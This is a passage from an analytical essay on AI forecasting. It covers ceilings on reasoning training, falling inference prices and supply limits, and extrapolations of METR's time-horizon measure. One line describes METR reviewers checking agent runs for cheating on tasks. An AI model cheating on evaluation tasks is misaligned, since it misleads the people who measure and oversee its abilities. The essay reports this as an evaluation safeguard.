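Training methods had different performance ceilings, and those that looked better early on sometimes ended up worse. Khatri and colleagues found that some surprisingly small choices had large effects.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
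| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model with a sixth of the training compute |
| Dropping problems the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Generating new answers while the model updates | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
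| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little difference |

The first row deals with a numerical problem. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to this difference. More precise arithmetic reduced the mismatch. A curve fitted before this fix would have shown a plateau at 52%, which might have been mistaken for a limit of the model.

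ScaleRL combines the best choices and had a ceiling of about 61%, higher than those of the established methods it was compared with. When Khatri and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time, the ceiling barely changed, even without the precision fix, and training mainly became less efficient. An improvement's effect therefore depends on what else is in the recipe. The number of attempts per problem also made little difference at a fixed batch size, although *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number grows with the compute budget before levelling off.

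Both sides can find support in these results. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, reasoning training levels off, even with the best recipes of 2025. But the ceiling rose with better algorithms, larger models and longer answers, all of which developers change from one generation to the next. The benefit of longer answers fits Ord's view that much of the gain depends on using more tokens. The formula can't predict where the ceiling will be after a developer changes the model and the problems.

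### Straight lines and bends in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 show few signs of a plateau. Microsoft AI sustained log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps, starting from a model that had not been trained on examples of written-out reasoning. Meta also reported log-linear growth on its training problems, and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not been trained on. Both companies were presenting new models, and Meta plotted steps instead of compute, which would hide any rise in compute per step. Ord also assumed a log-linear trend, which counts against an early ceiling but doesn't show that the next tenfold increase in compute is worth the price.

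Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how easily one can tell a straight line from an S-curve. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on mathematics problems in one run and on a mixture of mathematics and coding in another. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau. A forecaster at step 200 would have had no good way to predict this difference. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

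*Predictable GRPO* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect gains to level off, deriving a levelling-off curve from a simplified model of the training process. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that straight lines and S-curves can both be close approximations over a limited range, which explains why studies of short runs keep finding both.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that pretraining affects how much a model gains from further reinforcement learning. They used chess because it let them complete many full training runs. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen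 more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

Ord's exchange rate comes from a few models with similar pretraining losses, so it may not hold for better-pretrained ones. If the chess result carries over, the pretraining gains of 2026 should have made reasoning training more productive. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. For the smallest model in this comparison, that share rose from 5% to 32%, and their fitted law gives about 20% to 28% across a range of larger models. This supports spending more on reinforcement learning as budgets grow, but not replacing pretraining with it. The law covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, about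 half a million times less than Grok 4's training run, so frontier developers can't rely on the percentages.

Reinforcement learning did much less to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger chess models, that chance stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

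Cheng and colleagues most often saw the same trade-off in language models, with training improving single attempts but reducing the number of problems solved in 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Meta also reported gains with both one attempt and 16, though on its training problems. Training that improves only the single attempt mainly reduces the need for repeated attempts, but if it also raises the success rate over many attempts, the model can solve problems that the older one would have missed in the same number of attempts.

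## How much more inference can falling prices and new hardware pay for?

Ord argues that the gains from reasoning training come mainly from longer answers, and he expects inference compute per task to level off once customers won't pay for more. Cheaper tokens and new chips would delay that. Estimates of the delay depend partly on which price a forecaster uses.

### Token prices and the price of a result

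Providers list a price per token for each model. The price of a fixed capability depends on those list prices, but it also falls when a cheaper model becomes good enough or a new model reaches the answer in fewer tokens.

Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. New models cost about as much as the models they surpassed, so customers gained mainly by getting better models. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year.

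In February 2026, Epoch AI gave an example in which the price per token rose while the cost of reaching a given score fell. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, nearly nine times fewer. Each of its tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year.

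Long-run price charts often mix the two rates. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or almost fourfold a year. But a median across different models can fall just because companies release more small ones.

### How to count one gain twice

Suppose a job takes 10 million tokens today, and a new model can do it with 2 million a year from now.

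| | Today | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed | 10 million | 2 million | 5 times fewer |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | 2 times cheaper |
| Cost of the job | $100 | $10 | 10 times cheaper |

The price of this capability has fallen tenfold, which already includes the twofold fall in token prices. A forecaster who multiplies the two figures counts the cheaper tokens twice and gets a cost of $5 instead of $10. If the rates hold for three years, the same mistake gives an 8,000-fold fall instead of the correct 1,000-fold.

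The same error can inflate a forecast of scores. A customer who still spends $100 gets 20 million tokens from the new model, twice as many as before. Each new token does the work of five old ones, so the $100 now buys the equivalent of ten times as much inference from the old model. In the invented model from the first section, a tenfold increase adds 15 points to the score. A forecast counts the fivefold benefit twice if it treats the tenfold price fall as ten times more tokens and then multiplies by five for the better model. It would then predict a gain of about 25 points from a 50-fold increase.

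Ord's ARC-AGI forecast avoided this mistake by multiplying separate rates for algorithms and hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the total cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After using open models to remove the effect of competition and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. The five- to tenfold rate already includes hardware progress, so multiplying it by a separate rate for chips counts that progress twice.

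### How fast is the price of a fixed capability falling?

Gundlach and colleagues' range matches Epoch AI's rough estimate from February 2026. The decline comes partly from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's output. Epoch AI warned that models below a certain size may never be strong general agents, however developers train them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle.

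In September, Epoch AI published the more rigorous analysis it had promised. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the annual decline at 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

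The decline in cost slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, which helps customers but doesn't let the same chips produce more tokens.

| What is held constant | Period | Yearly fall in price |
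|---|---|---|
| The model, priced per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Capability, priced per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Benchmark score, cheapest models (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Benchmark score, cheapest model (Roodman) | Since 2023 | 13-fold |

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, gives an even higher figure of about thirtyfold in a year, based on measured costs per task.

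Zhu's rates are lower partly because they cover the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level, and because prices per token don't reflect any savings from shorter reasoning. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task but couldn't establish one. That isn't strong evidence against Roodman's result, since Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. A better reason for caution is that Zhu's capability-adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026.

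One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. Another argued that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and that its full cost probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. Neither reader gave figures, but the second objection is a good reason not to apply a 13-fold rate to open-ended work.

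### Will customers pay more per query?

Epoch AI concluded from the falling prices that the burden of inference costs may be temporary. That is true for customers who are happy with last year's results, but those who always want the best available result keep facing large bills. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant.

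In a discussion of the October essay, Ord argued that there is a limit. Because inference costs recur with every use, finding more customers doesn't help cover them. To use ten times as much inference per query, a company needs tokens at a tenth of the cost or customers who will pay ten times as much per query.

Ord noted that many consumers pay about $20 a month for AI, or roughly $1 a day, so a thousandfold increase in inference would cost them $1,000 a day at current prices. Ord thought few people would pay more than about $10 a day in the near future, since $3,650 a year is already much more than they spend on a phone and computer. Spending might reach $30 a day, about the cost of owning a car, but only if people also used AI much more. Consumers could therefore pay for one tenfold increase in inference per query. After that, inference per query could grow only as fast as efficiency improves,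 which Ord took to be about threefold a year.

A commenter replied that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, for which people will pay more. Ord accepted that this might happen in fields such as coding, but doubted that it would go far.

Spending by software engineers has since passed Ord's consumer limits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. However, these figures measure total use. An engineer who sends 300 times as many queries as a consumer may pay no more for each one, so the figures don't settle the disagreement about how much users are willing to pay per query.

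### How fast is the supply of inference growing?

Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Josh You calculated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

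Inference capacity depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. To write each token, a system has to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. One pass through them can serve hundreds of users at once, but the chips often have to wait for data. Memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world can produce with a model of fixed size to grow at about the slower rate, 3.4-fold a year.

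A later estimate is higher. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Nvidia reports much larger gains for its newest system, Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) puts its cost per token for coding agents at 1/35 of the previous system's. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold improvement per watt in a later industry benchmark. These are a manufacturer's results on workloads that suit the product, and new systems take years to make up most of the installed stock. Growth rates for total capacity already include better chips as they arrive, so multiplying those rates by Nvidia's gains would again count the same improvement twice.

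Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. Whether demand has already overtaken supply depends mostly on how long the requests are. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens they could produce each second if they all ran Kimi K2.6.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
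|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The high estimate is eight times what these chips could supply for the longest requests. The low estimate is a hundredth of what they could supply for the shortest requests, and at current growth rates demand would take more than four years to catch up with that supply.

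The table also shows that an agent with a long history to read uses far more capacity for each token it writes. A task that is ten times longer can therefore take more than ten times the capacity.

### Shares and shortages

Companies could also make a one-time gain by using more of their chips to serve customers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, assume that 20% of total compute serves paid inference, which they call conservative. If that is right, raising the share to 40% would double the supply, and using every chip would raise it only fivefold. The top labs could make another one-time gain by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that these labs don't use most of the world's chips today, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

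Memory is the main bottleneck in chip production. Li and Bye base their projection of AI hardware through 2027 on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Ordinary memory is scarce too. Alderson reports in a blog post that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects substantial relief only when new factories open in 2028. Power seems less of an obstacle to the overall trend, although waiting for it may delay individual projects. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and Epoch AI expects training compute and power to keep growing through 2030.

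Customers noticed the shortage in spring 2026. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding tool Claude Code had said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Companies short of chips can ration inference in these ways without changing the price per token.

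### How long will people wait?

A model generates its reasoning one token after another, so longer reasoning takes more time even if money and chips are plentiful. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models typically produced 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user. At 35 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 48 minutes, a million take about 8 hours, and 10 million take more than three days.

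Providers can generate answers faster by having fewer users share a system, but this makes each token much more expensive. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives benchmark results for Vera Rubin. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, each user got about 32 tokens per second, and the system produced nearly 49,000 per second in total. With five requests, each user got 161 per second, but the total was only about 800. If both tests used the same amount of hardware, each token cost about 60 times as much when answers were generated five times faster.

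Each step also has a minimum delay that doesn't depend on the number of users. Epoch AI estimated this delay at about 5 milliseconds by fitting its model to measured speeds. At one token per step, a million tokens would take at least 83 minutes. Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps by having a small model draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together. This roughly triples generation speed.

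Running several attempts or agents in parallel avoids much of the wait, but it can't replace a long argument in which every step depends on the one before.

### An example over three years

The table starts with a coding task for which an agent writes 100,000 tokens in December 2026. It shows how much that number could grow by December 2029 under each of the three limits, with a model of the same size.

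| Limit | Assumptions | Possible increase | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Token costs fall at Ord's rate, and customers pay ten times as much per task | 32 × 10 ≈ 320-fold | 2.5 |
| Capacity | Supply grows 3.4-fold a year, the share for paid inference doubles, and the number of tasks doubles every year | 39 × 2 / 8 ≈ 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Waiting time | Users accept 8 hours instead of 48 minutes, at the same speed | 10-fold | 1.0 |

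The lowest limit determines how much inference can grow, so these figures shouldn't be added together. In this example, the average task could use about ten times as many tokens in three years, or about a million.

The capacity limit is the most sensitive to the assumptions. If the number of tasks triples every year instead of doubling, the possible increase shrinks to about threefold. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, a 24-fold increase is possible, but only a 4-fold increase is possible if supply grows 2.5-fold a year. The money limit is probably too high, because it assumes that providers pass on all their savings. If token prices stay almost flat, as Zhu found for individual models, the money limit also drops to about tenfold.

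Capacity limits how much inference the average task can use, but customers with very valuable work can use more by outbidding others. Such a customer could use 100 times as many tokens as today by running ten agents in parallel for 8 hours.

Even if token use can grow only tenfold, results could still improve a lot. If the price of a given level of capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a task will cost 125 to 1,000 times less at the end of 2029 than it does today. If token prices barely fall, most of that drop would have to come from better models and shorter reasoning.

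## What do extrapolations of task length predict?

Some forecasts use chips, prices and training budgets to estimate how much compute developers can add. Others instead extend a trend in what the best models can do, most commonly METR's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time. If the horizon took longer to double, frontier progress would have slowed, but this wouldn't show whether reasoning training, longer answers or pretraining was responsible.

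Many forecasters rely on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025, after timing people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

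1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as possible. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that it had enough tokens.
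3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(H / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with H = 16 hours and b = 0.6, the formula gives these results:

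| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12% |

This model's 80% horizon is only a fifth of its 50% horizon, so it matters which of the two a forecast uses.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among 16-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

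The tasks also have to be single pieces of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Because the people METR times are new to each task, the task lengths resemble the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a further update, which included tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives that update's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information.

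| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

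Not all of the drop to 4.3 months reflects faster progress. About half of the difference between 196 and 131 days comes from starting the trend later, since the doubling time on the old suite was 165 days for models since 2023. The other half comes mainly from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

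The drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is also weak evidence of a further speed-up, because the estimate depends heavily on where the trend starts. The January data already gave 2.9 months for models released since 2024.

A rough check supports the November figure. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the January suite. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week. Going from 1 hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings. METR published its update 21 months after Sonnet 3.7 came out, so each doubling took 3.9 months. The true pace was slightly faster, since GPT-6 was available before the update. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only eight hours.

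### Turning a doubling time into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate,

months to target = doubling time × log2(target / current horizon)

A convenient starting point is 16 hours in May 2026. This is the task length above which METR warned that measurements on its suite were unreliable, not a particular model's score. METR added the warning along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

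| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | 3.6 months each | 4.3 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 30 months | 49 months |

The best models would therefore reach a month-long horizon in May 2027, summer 2027 or spring 2028. The dates for a year-long horizon are further apart, running from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because the choice of doubling time matters more for more distant targets.

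The week-long horizon reported in November 2026 fits the two faster doubling rates. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would not have reached a week until February 2027. Counting again from 40 hours in November, it would reach a month 7, 9 or 14 months later, between mid-2027 and early 2028, depending on the doubling rate.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. In the invented example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it would reach one month about 8, 10 or 16 months later. METR has found very similar growth at both levels, which suggests the delay should stay roughly constant. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability too, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

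### Why the trend can't show where it ends

This calculation cannot predict that growth will level off, because its formula has no term for chips, money or training problems, and a time horizon has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon passes 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career, in early 2030.

METR tried fitting other curves to the task lengths of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a finite date. METR also thinks a logistic curve over time, which would rise and then level off, fits poorly because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

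On a logistic curve with a ceiling of L hours, the relative growth rate at a horizon of H hours is lower than the initial rate by the fraction H / L.

| Current horizon | Slowdown if the ceiling is 100 hours | Slowdown if the ceiling is 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 hours | 5% | 0.5% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 1.6% |
| 40 hours | 40% | 4% |

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or roughly 20% either side of the estimate. With data that imprecise, a forecaster could not have distinguished a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 1,000 when the best models had horizons of 5 hours, or even 16. The growth to about 40 hours is some evidence against a ceiling as low as 100 hours, but almost no evidence for or against one of 1,000.

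So the lack of a visible slowdown rules out only a ceiling close to current performance. Predicting a later ceiling requires a theory of what drives the growth, such as the models that link horizons to compute.

### Forecasts that events have tested

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt revisited an argument that much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce very fast progress that year, bringing the 50% horizon to 8 hours by August. GPT-5 had only just passed 2 hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress had sped up without a very large jump. The first estimate above 8 hours came about six months later, in February 2026.

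In response to METR's January 2026 update, another forecaster expected growth in task length to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. This is similar to Josh You's argument about catch-up growth. The slowdown had not appeared as of November 2026, but the argument could still be right, because the forecast also covers 2027 and outsiders don't know how large reinforcement learning's share has become. The improvement in pretraining during 2026 may also have made up for slower growth in reasoning training.

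*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to revise within two months. In mid-January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

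METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative. The week-long horizon reported in November is around the 80th percentile of that forecast, with more than a month of the year left.

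METR's estimate of a 4.3-month doubling time came out later in January, too late for Cotra to use in her forecast. It gives a horizon of about 43 hours at the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on the new suite. The recent rate was therefore a much better predictor of this year's progress than the long-run rate.

But a doubling time estimated from only a few models can mislead. On the old suite, METR estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 173 minutes in November, which is one doubling in about eight months. A month later, it added Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. That one model cut the doubling time since o3 to five months, and the apparent slowdown disappeared.

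### How reliable are the long horizons?

METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a forecast that starts from the lower end will reach a month-long horizon almost 16 months later than one that starts from the upper end.

The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of a model's 50% point to locate it precisely. The January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Timing people on long tasks is slow. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or about 19 working months, even if every attempt succeeded.

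*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the measured human completion times matter. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the models' time horizons by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because averaging only the successful times makes hard tasks look too short.

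A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons much further. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

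A factor of 2.3 in task length equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about four to five months at recent rates. That is a modest error in a date two years away, but a factor of 2.3 matters a lot to someone judging what a model can do today.

METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test. If so, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than their listed times, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR measured. The measured horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the longest tasks really took twice their listed times and the short tasks' times were correct, the horizon would have doubled 7.5 times, and the doubling time would be about 13% shorter.

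Fithian raises a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption when fitting data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

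GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easy stretch in 2023, so trends that begin with it probably overstate how quickly models gained ability. The easy stretch can't explain all of the recent growth, though, because the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude Sonnet 3.7 (60 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), which were both already past the 30-minute mark.

### Do the horizons carry over to ordinary work?

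METR's suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and computer-security tasks, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different time horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

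Easy checking also makes a task suitable for reasoning training. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can grade answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

METR tested this more directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results on open-ended tasks did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed these more creative tests.

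Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result. Six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

The largest numerical gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam used 80% horizons and estimated the benchmark-based ones from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they aren't METR's own measurements.

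Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less informative about the gap between benchmarks and real work, because they compare the best model available with the models the two companies had measured.

Naam discusses three replies: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail regardless of length. For example, an employee might ask for something that depends on a file the model can't open. The table shows what happens to the invented model with a 16-hour horizon when a share of its tasks is impossible.

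| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10% | 12.4 hours | 87 minutes |
| 15% | 10.6 hours | 39 minutes |
| 19% | 9.2 hours | 6 minutes |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is about 32 times shorter, although the model is just as capable on everything else. At 20%, it has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls by less than half. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore show much more clearly how far the benchmarks overstate what models can do. But an employer would still have to supervise a tool that fails on one short task in five, whatever the reason.

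If internal horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones, even a large gap would only delay the extrapolated dates by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling or 22 months at 4.3. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, especially if employees gave the models harder work as the models improved.

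## Is the growth in task length being bought with unsustainable spending?

METR's time horizons do not account for the cost of running an agent. An agent that can do a month-long task is of little use to an employer if running it costs more than a month's wages. If developers have lengthened horizons by spending ever more on each hour of human work replaced, horizons could keep growing after the gains have stopped being worth their cost. Two analyses of METR's data reach different conclusions about whether the cost ratio, an agent's cost as a share of human pay, has been rising.

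### Reading hourly costs off METR's chart

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are human hours, so an agent that spends $10 on a task that takes people two hours costs $5 an hour.

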